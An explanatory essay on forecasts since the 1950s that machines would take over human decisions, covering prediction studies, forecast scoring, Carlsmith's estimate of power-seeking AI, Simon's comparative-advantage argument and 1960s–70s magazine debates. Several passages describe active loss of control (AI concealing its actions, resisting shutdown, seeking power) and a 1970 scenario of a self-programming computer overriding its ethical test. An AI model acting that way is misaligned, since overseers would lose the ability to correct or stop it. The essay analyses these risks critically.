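# Forecasts that machines will take over human decisions within 15 to 30 years

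## What the forecasts claim and how they can be judged

Since the late 1950s, scientists and magazine writers have predicted that computers will make the decisions that people now make, such as who gets credit, what a company produces, and when an army fires. They usually expect this to happen within 15 to 30 years.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 to 2012 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for a machine that performs about as well as a person. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that more than a third of the 95 put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. The first analysis of the same data, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), also found that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*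 (Grace, 2016) traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. When the forecasters were regrouped by profession, the dates still clustered, with 36% of all the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, including 27% of those by AI researchers and 47% of those by futurists. The dates may also be biased early, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, because optimists are more likely to become experts in the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

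All 95 dates are estimates of when a machine will be able to do something. Whether people will let machines make decisions, and whether they could later change their minds, are separate questions, but forecasters usually treat all three as one.

### Capability, delegation and loss of control

In decision support, a machine informs or recommends, and a person decides. For example, a woman asks her bank for a loan to open a bakery, and software estimates the chance that she will repay. A loan officer reads the estimate, asks about the lease on the shop, and decides for himself whether to approve the loan.

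Capability means how good the software's choices would be if the bank acted on them. The bank can measure this without giving the software any power, by running it on ten thousand old applications and checking whether the applicants it picks would have repaid more often than those the officers picked.

A bank delegates loan decisions when it lets software approve or refuse applications. A baker who applies gets her answer in four seconds. The bank can still withdraw the software's permission to decide. If the software starts refusing every bakery in town, a manager can switch it off and have loan officers decide the applications again.

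Loss of control means that the manager can no longer do this. Perhaps the bank let its officers go years ago, nobody left can judge an application by hand, and every rival answers in seconds. She still has the legal right to switch the software off, but doing so would end the bank's lending. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions because of competition and trust, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the AI system works against oversight, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds in its definition.

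Delegation could lead to passive loss of control if people lose the skills they no longer use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. This is a modest effect from a single study, and far less serious than a bank being unable to lend without its software, but it is consistent with delegation weakening people's skills.

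A loan officer's signature does not prove that he made the decision. An officer who approves two hundred recommendations a day may have stopped deciding anything, and if he would have signed whatever appeared on the screen, the machine's choice has replaced his. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to machines in this way automation bias. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. An officer who answers for bad loans may check more carefully than someone labelling data, and the size of the bias does seem to vary with the task and with who is accountable.

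Any one of the three claims can be true while another is false. A bank may have software that outperforms its officers and keep the officers anyway, because the law requires them or customers like them. It may also hand over decisions to software that is worse than its staff but far cheaper. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that AI far below superhuman level can already take some of that control away from people, without gaining any itself. On their account, control also comes in degrees and belongs to a particular person or group. The bank could lose control of lending while the banking regulator keeps its control. The baker never had any say in how the bank decides, so a forecast that "we" will lose control has to specify who "we" are.

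### What makes a forecast scoreable

Before anyone can score a forecast, it needs a date, a resolution criterion and a probability.

A resolution criterion is the observable fact, fixed in advance, that settles whether a forecast came true. "Machines will run the banks by 2045" has a date but no such criterion, so it can never be proved wrong, because a believer could always cite the banks' software even if a sceptic cited their boards of directors. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" for 2040, leaving readers to work out what would count as one and, more importantly, what would not. A forecaster could instead write, "In 2045, according to the regulator's figures, more than half of the consumer loan applications in Britain will receive an answer that no person reviewed." People could look up the answer, though they could still quarrel with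 the wording because it misses applications that an officer signs without reading. A count of how often officers overrule the software would reveal such cases.

That criterion covers delegation. A criterion for capability is easier to write, because the software can be tested on old applications. Loss of control is by far the hardest to write one for. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper on safety engineering, quotes the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The bank's manager, who can shut the software down but cannot afford to, has arguably lost control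 under the second definition but not the first. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of such definitions and concludes that they differ too much for a common one to emerge. Also, nobody can observe that a decision is irreversible until somebody tries to reverse it, and a bank that is happy with its software has no reason to try.

The probability matters because "likely" is compatible with almost any outcome. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 or 0.36. A single result proves little, since events correctly given a probability of 0.6 still fail to happen four times in ten. Forecasters show their skill over many results, and those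 who look 30 years ahead see very few. Armstrong and colleagues treat this lack of feedback as one of the main reasons to expect poor judgement about AI dates, even from experts.

Many forecasts give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Readers tend to take this date for a promise, but a forecaster whose median is 2045 thinks there is about an even chance that the event won't have happened by 2046. The median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 even if one gives a 5% chance that the event happens before 2035, while the other gives a 35% chance of that and a 30% chance that it never happens. The difference matters to a bank deciding whether to train new loan officers this year. Anyone who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date to give.

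Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of the 95 predictions a single median date, which made them comparable but lost some detail. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), astronomers can predict eclipses centuries in advance, but the most one might hope for from experts on a technology is a range of years.

### From a trend to a loss of control

The usual forecast has four steps, any of which could fail: a measured trend continues, the trend makes machines more capable, greater capability leads people to delegate widely, and wide delegation ends in loss of control.

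Using a trend to predict when machines will gain a capability requires a separate judgement about what that capability needs. Suppose an expert holds that human-level AI will come once computers reach a certain power, and reads the year off Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Even if the curve is accurate, Armstrong and colleagues point out, one still has to trust the expert that this much computing power is enough. They distinguish problems that can be solved with sustained work and resources, where people can predict the pace of progress fairly well, from problems that need a new idea, where they mostly cannot.

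A worked example shows what happens further along. The numbers are invented. Let the chance that machines are capable of the decisions in question by some date be 0.6. Let the chance of wide delegation, given capability, be 0.5, and the chance that people cannot take the decisions back, given that they have delegated them, be 0.4. Then, reading the upright bar as "given":

P(all three) = P(capability) × P(delegation | capability) × P(irreversibility | capability and delegation) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

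In 60 of 100 imagined futures, capable machines exist by the forecast date. In 30 of those 60, people hand many decisions to them, and in 12 of those 30, people cannot take those decisions back.

Suppose new evidence about computing power makes capability all but certain. The 0.6 becomes 1, but the product rises only to 0.20, because the evidence doesn't change the other two numbers. Confidence in capability is therefore not enough to justify confidence that loss of control will follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about active loss of control, which requires more than a capable AI system. The system must also tend to use its abilities against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

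Each later probability has to be conditional on the earlier links having held. In the example, if people delegate only to capable machines, the overall chance of wide delegation is 0.30 and the overall chance of irreversible delegation is 0.12. Someone who multiplied those overall chances together would get 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.12, or about 0.02, and would have counted the doubt about capability three times. A subtler version of the mistake is to estimate irreversibility from a bank today, which can switch its software off, when the 0.4 applies to a future bank that has relied on capable software for years. The 0.5 also has to allow for the possibility that capability arrives only a year before the forecast date, leaving one year for everyone to delegate.

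The product can also be too low, because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, banks might hand many decisions to cheap software that is worse than their officers and then be unable to reverse the change.

A real calculation of this kind is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It has six links:

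| Link, each given the ones before | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best people at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
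| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six conditional probabilities gives about 5%, although the first is 65%. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in 2022. He cautions against putting much trust in either figure, since his low and high guesses for the probabilities gave results from roughly 1% to 40%, and he thinks the premises are worded too loosely for a prediction market. He also warns that people may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine having really learned that the earlier premises were true. Adding premises can also lower the total if forecasters avoid very high probabilities. As a partial check, he reduced the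 six premises to three and again got about 5%.

Disputes about the later links involve separate arguments. Much of the case for active loss of control rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek them whatever its goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of this thesis fail to establish the strong version that the case requires. His objection is compatible with any forecast of computing growth.

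Experiments do not yet provide a probability to replace the 0.4 either. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and autonomous replication and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". They state that this phrase rates the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Their review covers systems from mid-2025 or earlier and excludes passive loss of control.

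### What the forecasts usually rest on

Four supports recur.

- **Computing power:** forecasters extend the long rise in computation per dollar to the year when a machine should match some estimate of what the human brain does.
- **Measured AI performance:** they extend test results instead, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.
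- **Machines improving machines:** if AI systems can design better AI systems, progress might speed up sharply, in what writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion.
- **Economic or military competition:** a company or an army that waits for people to decide may lose to a rival that does not wait.

Computing power, test results and self-improvement bear on capability. Self-improvement also has some bearing on irreversibility because, as Carlsmith notes, faster progress leaves people less time to learn from failures and correct them. Competition bears mainly on delegation, but it can also make delegation hard to undo. The manager in the loan example cannot realistically switch off her software while every other bank in town answers in seconds.

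## Companies run by machines by 1985: Simon, Leavitt and Whisler

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two professors of management, published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, when American companies had been using computers for about three years. They asked who would make a company's decisions once computers had spread. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, considered a similar question about 1985 in his essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?"

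### A company without a middle

Middle managers work between the executives who set a company's policy and the supervisors who oversee its daily work. Haas (1969), in *Middle Managers' Expectations of the Future World of Work*, attributes these predictions to Leavitt and Whisler:

- The new information technology would affect middle and top management most.
- Much of what middle managers did would become programmed, meaning that someone would reduce it to a set procedure, and companies would pass this work down to lower levels.
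- The less programmed, more creative work would move up to top management.
- Planning would also become a job for the top.
- Companies would need far fewer middle managers, and the job as people knew it in 1958 would largely disappear.

They expected some kinds of work to change sooner than others, depending on how easily a company could measure the work, how strong the economic pressure was, and whether the people doing it would accept the change. For instance, production was easier to program than labour relations.

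The forecast rested on the view that middle managers mostly carry information up and instructions down. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) attributes this view to forecasters in this tradition. For example, a regional manager might collect sales figures from twelve shops, summarise them for head office and pass the orders back. If head office can read each shop's figures directly, it can decide without him. These forecasters expected companies to become hourglass-shaped, with executives at the top, clerks and supervisors at the bottom, and hardly anyone between.

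Leavitt and Whisler predicted that machines would take over only some decisions. Others would pass from many managers to a few top executives, who would control more than before. The regional manager would lose his say either way.

### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

Simon sorted decisions by whether an organisation has a procedure for making them. A programmed decision is routine and comes up often enough that people have worked out how to handle it. A nonprogrammed decision is new, or too vague for any procedure, so somebody has to use judgement. Most decisions fall between the two.

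A decision can be programmed without a computer. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in 1966, Klahr and Leavitt give the example of a large manufacturer's payroll before computers. The company split the work into fixed steps and gave each step to particular clerks, so a computer program could later replace the whole arrangement. Scheduling a factory's production is less structured, and the people who do it need more freedom. When executives consider whether to expand the company's plant, nobody can set the steps in advance, and it may not be clear when they have solved the problem.

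In a 1957 talk written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, Simon said that executives spend most of their time on problems the two men called ill-structured. In their example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words and has no equation to solve. They thought that computers could learn to handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search for an answer without guaranteeing one. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the talk at length.

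This belief lay behind Simon's prediction in the 1960 essay that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Simon thought that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years but would take longer to match the eyes, hands and legs.

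### Why people would keep work that machines could do

Simon added that having such machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". To predict their use, he relied on comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever gives up the least other work by doing it. The best performer at a task may therefore leave it to someone who does it less well.

In his example, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equally good results. The computers should then make the investment decisions while the executives handle the grievances.

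To see why, let an executive make one investment decision or settle one grievance per hour. A computer can make 100 investment decisions or settle ten grievances in the same time. The company has one hour of computer time, 20 hours of executives' time, and ten grievances to settle. (Apart from Simon's two ratios, the numbers are invented.)

| Who settles the ten grievances | Investment decisions by the computer | Investment decisions by executives | Total |
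|---|---|---|---|
| The computer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The executives | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The computer is better at both tasks, but the company gets more than five times as many investment decisions if it leaves the grievances to people. The computer could make 100 investment decisions in an hour it spends on grievances, while executives could make only ten in the ten hours they need to handle the same grievances.

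The argument depends on computer time being scarce. If an executive costs $20 an hour and settles one grievance in that time, settling ten costs $200. If a computer can settle ten in an hour, the company will keep executives on this work while an extra hour of computer time costs more than $200. If computer time falls to $5 an hour, an executive can compete only by working for 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage determines which tasks people will keep, but those tasks may not pay a living wage.

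Simon's argument sounds reassuring about jobs, but even if it is right, machines could still take over many human decisions, including important ones. In his own example, the machine decides where the company's money goes. Investment was a realistic choice, since a program that imitated a bank's trust officer appeared soon afterwards.

Simon's most famous line, his 1960 claim that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", comes from the same argument. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the surrounding paragraph, in which that sentence begins with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough ground or with certain machinery, such as earth-movers, in some nonprogrammed problem-solving, and in some face-to-face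 services. People would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more of the work of maintaining the system that did it.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like human-level AI, since he left people an advantage in so many areas. But people can have a comparative advantage in some work even if machines are better at all of it, as with the executives in the example. The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to take every job by 1980, but it does little to soften his claim about what they would be able to do.

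### The ten-year predictions of 1957

In the 1957 talk, Simon and Newell supported that claim by pointing to a handful of programs and the speed of research, not to a measured trend. One program could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of mathematical theorems, and others played checkers, designed small electric motors or composed music. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

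The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. This more or less came true in 1997, forty years after the prediction, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match.

The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer had clearly done so by 1967. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra, but a mathematician, not the program, had come up with the conjecture in the 1930s.

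The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many. A competent judge had already told Simon that music from the University of Illinois's computer was interesting, so the prediction could have been counted as met almost at once or as still unmet decades later, depending on how strictly it was scored.

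The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information, but few wrote their theories as programs, and whether the prediction came true depends on how loosely one reads "qualitative statements". According to Langlois, Simon said in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. The chess prediction was also the only one of the four with a clear criterion for judging whether it was right.

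Computers took longer to master chess than Simon and Newell had predicted, and success at chess did not bring what other early researchers had hoped for. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser cites, those researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue could beat the world champion, but it could not do managerial work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

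### What machines could do by 1985

The technology Simon forecast did not arrive by 1985. In the mid-1980s the commercial successes in AI were expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow problem. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook account of one of them, R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for computers and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. R1 was still far from performing "any and all human functions". Langlois wrote in 2002 that machines were still far from matching human perception and movement. He thought that whether they had matched human problem-solving depended on what counted as a match.

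Langlois nevertheless finds that the 1960 essay holds up remarkably well, mainly in its picture of human work. Simon expected machines to take over routine production and clerical tasks, leaving people to maintain and design systems, deal with the unexpected and serve other people. He thought that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". Langlois recognises the service economy in this description.

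Langlois also argues that the pattern should last, because it is usually cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build a machine that can cope with anything. Early explorers of the American West walked over rough ground, but the railway companies laid tracks so that their trains didn't have to cross it. He therefore expects companies to go on building machines that do a few things extremely well, with people handling whatever falls outside the machines' range. That conclusion depends on flexible machines being expensive, which is less obvious now that companies are trying out AI agents on many kinds of office work.

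Simon's reasoning may not explain his success. He predicted that people would keep flexible work even after machines could do it. People did keep it, but machines mostly couldn't do it, and anyone who doubted his forecast of the technology would also have expected that outcome. The occupations of 1985 or 2002 fit both explanations, so they can't show whether comparative advantage would protect human work, or human decisions, from machines that could do everything.

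### What companies handed over

Companies adopted computers readily and delegated many routine decisions to them. Klahr and Leavitt describe a Westinghouse computer centre that in the mid-1960s handled orders from more than a hundred sales offices. For each order, the computer found the goods at the warehouse nearest the customer, sent shipping instructions, printed the invoice and updated the stock records. If stock had run low, it calculated how much to reorder. It took less than three seconds on average to process a routine order before sending the instructions. Clerks, inventory controllers and supervisors had previously done this work.

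By the definitions used here, Westinghouse had displaced human decisions, because the machine's choice of warehouse took effect in place of a clerk's. The machine did not need to be able to think like a manager to do this. These were programmed decisions, and the company could have rewritten the formulas or gone back to clerks.

The same authors found that by 1966 computers had hardly affected top managers' jobs, and that middle line managers had "not been swept away". Companies were beginning to centralise their information, but the centralisation of decisions was "not so apparent", since people at every level could use central data to make as many decisions as before, or more. Leavitt, who had helped to write the 1958 forecast, pointed out that it was still 1966, not 1986.

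### What happened to middle managers

The organisational prediction did worse than the prediction that companies would use computers. The management writer Peter Drucker recalled that experts in the early 1950s had expected middle management to disappear by 1980, with a computer or the top executives making every decision. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*. Middle management began to boom just as the forecasts were circulating, and the boom lasted twenty years. Drucker wrote in another essay, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, that in many companies the layers between the first-line supervisor and the top had been growing three or four times faster than sales.

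A boom does not show that computers had no effect, because companies might have hired even more managers without them. Studies of particular organisations give better evidence of the effect, and Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen of them. Seven pointed towards fewer middle managers. In one, Whisler interviewed people in 19 insurance companies and found that computers had reduced the number of management levels and moved authority upwards. Another compared American industries between 1975 and 1985 and found that those investing more in information technology employed fewer managers, though the full effect took up to five years to appear.

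Nine studies suggested the opposite. At a shoe manufacturer, new computer systems cut clerical staff by 17% while managerial staff grew by more than 22%. A study of 254 city, county and state governments found that automation was associated with more levels of management. In 53 state employment agencies, computers freed junior managers from routine work, so their superiors delegated some decisions to them and took on some of their own bosses' decisions. A regional manager who no longer has to collect figures might, for example, start deciding which shops to close. This delegation is close to the reverse of what Leavitt and Whisler had expected.

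Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the nine studies gave the stronger evidence, but they declined to conclude that computers generally increase the number of middle managers. Many of the studies did not clearly define "middle manager", and some measured only changes in the managers' work or authority, which might lead to a change in their number.

They explain the conflict by who controls the computers and who makes the company's other decisions. Where top managers control both, middle managers mostly pass on information and make routine choices, which a computer can take over. Top managers also have a motive to replace them, because subordinates can withhold or distort what they report. Where middle managers control both, their work requires more judgement, and they use computers to enlarge their departments because their pay and status depend on department size. Where control is split, the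 effect should be small, and control of the computers should matter more than control of other decisions.

In one of the sixteen studies, which covered 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, computers in the plants were associated with decisions being made at lower levels, and computers at head office with decisions being made at higher levels.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer then tested their explanation on a gas distributor they call Energy Inc., which they chose because its top managers controlled nearly everything. Between 1988 and 1991, the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155, although total staff rose from 1,318 to 1,397. One group lost their jobs two years after the head of operations got direct access to the data they had managed.

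Most of the programs that made these cuts possible were already running before 1986, when the government deregulated the gas industry and competitors arrived. The company could have done without certain managers for years, but it cut them only when profits fell and competition pushed it to. This case only partly supports the explanation, because it covers a single company, with no decentralised one to compare it with.

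Forecasters soon predicted again that middle management would shrink. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, Drucker himself predicted in 1988 that the United States would lose more than 60% of its middle managers within a decade. Instead, the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, according to official figures in Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016). That count includes more than middle managers, and the whole workforce grew over the same period. But *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that middle managers' share of the American labour force has also risen.

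## Computers in charge of economies and armies: Fortune in 1964 and Life in 1970

Simon, Leavitt and Whisler wrote about who would run companies. Two later magazine articles discussed whether computers would also make decisions for governments and armies. Burck (1964) surveyed artificial intelligence research for the business magazine *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?* and concluded that people would stay in charge. Darrach wrote about some of the same researchers in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, for the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, and was much less sure of this.

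### Two separate fears

Burck named three fears about computers. The first was mass unemployment, which he covered in a few lines because *Fortune* had discussed it earlier in the same series. The second was that computers would become so intelligent that most people would have a humiliating, inferior place in the world. The third was that people would let computers make important decisions, including moral and social ones, because computers give such neat answers.

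The second fear concerns capability and the third concerns delegation. Burck recognised that people could delegate too much to machines that were not very clever. But he thought the third fear would be "academic" if the second came true, since a machine with more brainpower than people would also have better judgement. Greater brainpower does not guarantee better judgement, because a machine could be better than any general at working out how to win and still pursue the wrong goal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made this point in 1960, in a passage that History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reproduces. He warned that a military computer might choose a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything its own side cared about, including national survival.

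### Whether machines could outgrow their teachers

Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the optimists in Burck's article. He predicted that in thirty years, by 1994, computers would in many ways be smarter than people, but only after very smart people had worked very long hours. He thought a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and might never come if they loafed. Both forecasts were hard to prove wrong. The first was arguably true already, because computers were better than people at arithmetic in 1964, and the second ruled out little except success in under five years.

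Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, wrote a checkers program that could not examine every possible line of play, so he gave it two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other improved how the program evaluated positions. The program was soon beating him consistently, but Samuel attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

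Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing until somebody has shown it how to proceed. He expected programs to one day rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines. But people would first have to understand these tasks well enough to give the instructions, so he thought human understanding would stay ahead of the machines and people would therefore stay in control.

Samuel's own program complicates this argument, because he showed it how to learn and it came to play better than he could. A person can evidently set up a learning process without being able to do what the finished program does, or to follow every reason for its choices. Engineers who train neural networks today are in the same position.

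Samuel allowed one exception. A machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he put the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per brain cell and 1 cent per connection. That total looks wrong, because his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give $0.5 billion for the cells and $10 billion for the connections, about a hundred-millionth of his estimate. Samuel had a better reason for doubt, which was that nobody knew how the cells were connected.

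The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought the important difference between people and machines was their motives. Human thinking develops as a person grows up, involves emotion, and serves several motives at once. A loan officer considering a baker's application, for example, may want to protect the bank, treat her fairly, and avoid an argument with his manager. A program has only the goal someone gave it. Neisser thought this difference did not matter in technical work, where success is fairly simple to define, but mattered a great deal in business, military, moral and government decisions. People also expect a human decision maker to do the right thing when something unexpected happens, but a computer of the time could handle only what its programmer had anticipated.

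One researcher objected that nobody needs to copy human motives, because a computer can be programmed to do all sorts of things, including "acting just as foolishly as any human being". The researcher argued that a machine that reasons without irrelevant emotions might well decide better. Burck replied that the world is still full of people, and that if their motives matter to a problem, somebody has to tell the machine exactly what those motives are and what to do about them, which will not be easy.

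### Johnson and Kobler's warning, and Burck's answer

Burck took the case against delegating decisions to machines mainly from a November 1962 article in *Science* by David Johnson, an electrical engineer, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist. They cited a speech by the president of the National Machine Accountants Association, who had claimed that machines would soon make 80 to 90% of executive decisions in American industry. He gave no date, and the percentage depends on how one counts decisions. If choosing a warehouse for one order counts as much as choosing whether to build a factory, a machine could make 90% of a company's decisions while people still made all the important ones.

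Johnson and Kobler accepted that people would have to use computers more and more, but worried about the temptation to treat an unusual problem as a routine calculation. In their example, a computer plots the route of a new highway from physical factors and leaves out whether the road will be ugly. A planner uneasy about his own judgement may adopt the result anyway, because it is tidy and relieves him of responsibility. "An aura of respectability surrounds a computer output," they wrote. Such deference is close to what psychologists now call automation bias. Johnson and Kobler also feared that military systems would react too fast for the people who nominally made the decisions.

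Burck called these warnings one-sided and said they were based on supposition, not experience. His quotation from the article made that criticism look fairer than it was. In his version, Johnson and Kobler concluded that the need for caution "will be greater in the future", but they wrote in the original, reproduced by History of Information, that the need "already exists" and would become much greater. They believed they were describing something people were already doing.

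He conceded that only fools would ignore the warnings, and gave several reasons to expect people to heed them. Military experts were already studying the problem of speed. Writing a program forces people to state a problem thoroughly, so they could hardly overlook what the program left out. And most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that handed its judgement over to a machine would be an easy target for smart competitors.

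The argument from competition is the most interesting of these, but businesses lose money on bad decisions whether people or computers make them. A bank whose software lends to the wrong people will lose money to a bank with careful loan officers. If the software is as good as the officers and much cheaper, the bank that keeps its officers will lose instead. Burck's argument therefore favours human judgement only while machines are worse than people, as they clearly were at most business decisions in 1964. It also applies poorly to the highway, since a town that gets an ugly road cannot switch to a competing one, and to an army, which may not find out how good its computer's strategy is until a war starts.

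### The argument from dependence in Life

Darrach built his article around Shakey (he spelled it "Shaky"), a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute controlled by a computer in a nearby room. Many of the article's forecasts came from Minsky and his colleagues at Project MAC, a research group at MIT. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Many other researchers thought this timetable might be wishful, and a common remark was "give us 15 years", which meant 1985.

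The forecasts that people would hand decisions to computers had no dates. According to Darrach, AI experts believed that economic planners would gradually give computers nearly complete control of the national economy, and even the global one, because the economy was becoming so complex. The Department of Defense might have to let machines plan strategy and tactics to save money and react faster. In time, diplomats would defer to computers that predicted Soviet policy by simulating the Soviet state and the people, or computers, in power there.

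Darrach then used Minsky's remarks to argue that people might be unable to take such decisions back. The argument has six steps:

1. Telephone networks, power grids, airlines, food distribution and government offices already depend on computers, and could break down if someone disconnected them.
2. Complexity, cost and the need for speed will lead people to hand over more decisions, including some on which their survival depends.
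3. Nobody can guarantee that computers will decide in people's interests. Programmers could make a computer test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could override the test, without any malice.
4. People may not notice that something is wrong, because large computers are already difficult to monitor and future ones may be too complex to keep track of.
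5. If people do notice, they cannot afford to switch the system off. Minsky compared this to cutting off a country's food supply. He added that the Soviet Union was only about three years behind in AI and would have the United States at its mercy.
6. Once computers have control, people might therefore never get it back.

Minsky also feared that computers would design ever better computers, an idea I. J. Good had published in 1965, but the argument from dependence doesn't require this. Only its third step requires a machine far beyond those of 1970, and an ordinary mistake could take the place of that step. For example, a finance ministry might let a computer set taxes using a program that contains a wrong assumption about how much people save. If the ministry has dismissed its economists, it has passively lost control, like the bank that let its loan officers go, however stupid the computer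 is. The self-programming computer that overrides its ethical test adds active loss of control, which is much harder to show.

Dependence on computers is weak evidence that they will take over decisions. A telephone company may be unable to operate without its computer, but the computer only connects the numbers that callers dial, and the company still chooses its own policies. Most of Darrach's examples from 1970 showed this kind of dependence, while his forecasts were about computers choosing a country's economic plan or war strategy.

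The fifth step assumes that switching the system off is the only remedy. A government could also correct the program, go back to an older version, or keep enough economists and officers in practice to take over temporarily. The argument needs a reason why none of these would work. Perhaps the system resists correction, or nobody understands it well enough to correct it, or the government gave up its human backups to save money. The last of these requires no exotic technology, because the government must pay trained people every year but needs them as backups only when something goes wrong.

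The point about the Soviet Union is stronger, because it applies even if the system would be down for only a few days. Burck expected competitors to take advantage of a company that let a machine make its judgements, whereas in Minsky's example a rival takes advantage of a country that stops doing so. Both can be right, because competition discourages delegation while machines decide worse than people and encourages it once they decide better, or well enough at much greater speed.

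Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society. But the same rivalry would put a country that waited at a disadvantage. Minsky said that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, but that people there did not seem to understand.

### The program that imitated a trust officer

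Neither Burck nor Darrach could point to a computer that ran an economy or planned a war. The best evidence they had of a machine making a professional's decisions was a program that chose shares. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied how a bank's trust officer picked investments for clients. He broke the work into steps, such as appraising the state of the market, and wrote a program that followed them. He used the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell and Simon that solves a large problem by first solving smaller ones.

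Burck reported that in several tests the program predicted the officer's choices with astonishing accuracy, down to the number of shares. Darrach did not name Clarkson, but he was almost certainly describing the same work when he wrote that the program picked the same stock as the banker in 21 of 25 cases. The banker said its other four choices would have suited the portfolio just as well.

This result suggests that part of what looked like a banker's judgement followed rules regular enough to write down. In Simon's terms, a decision that seemed nonprogrammed was at least partly programmable.

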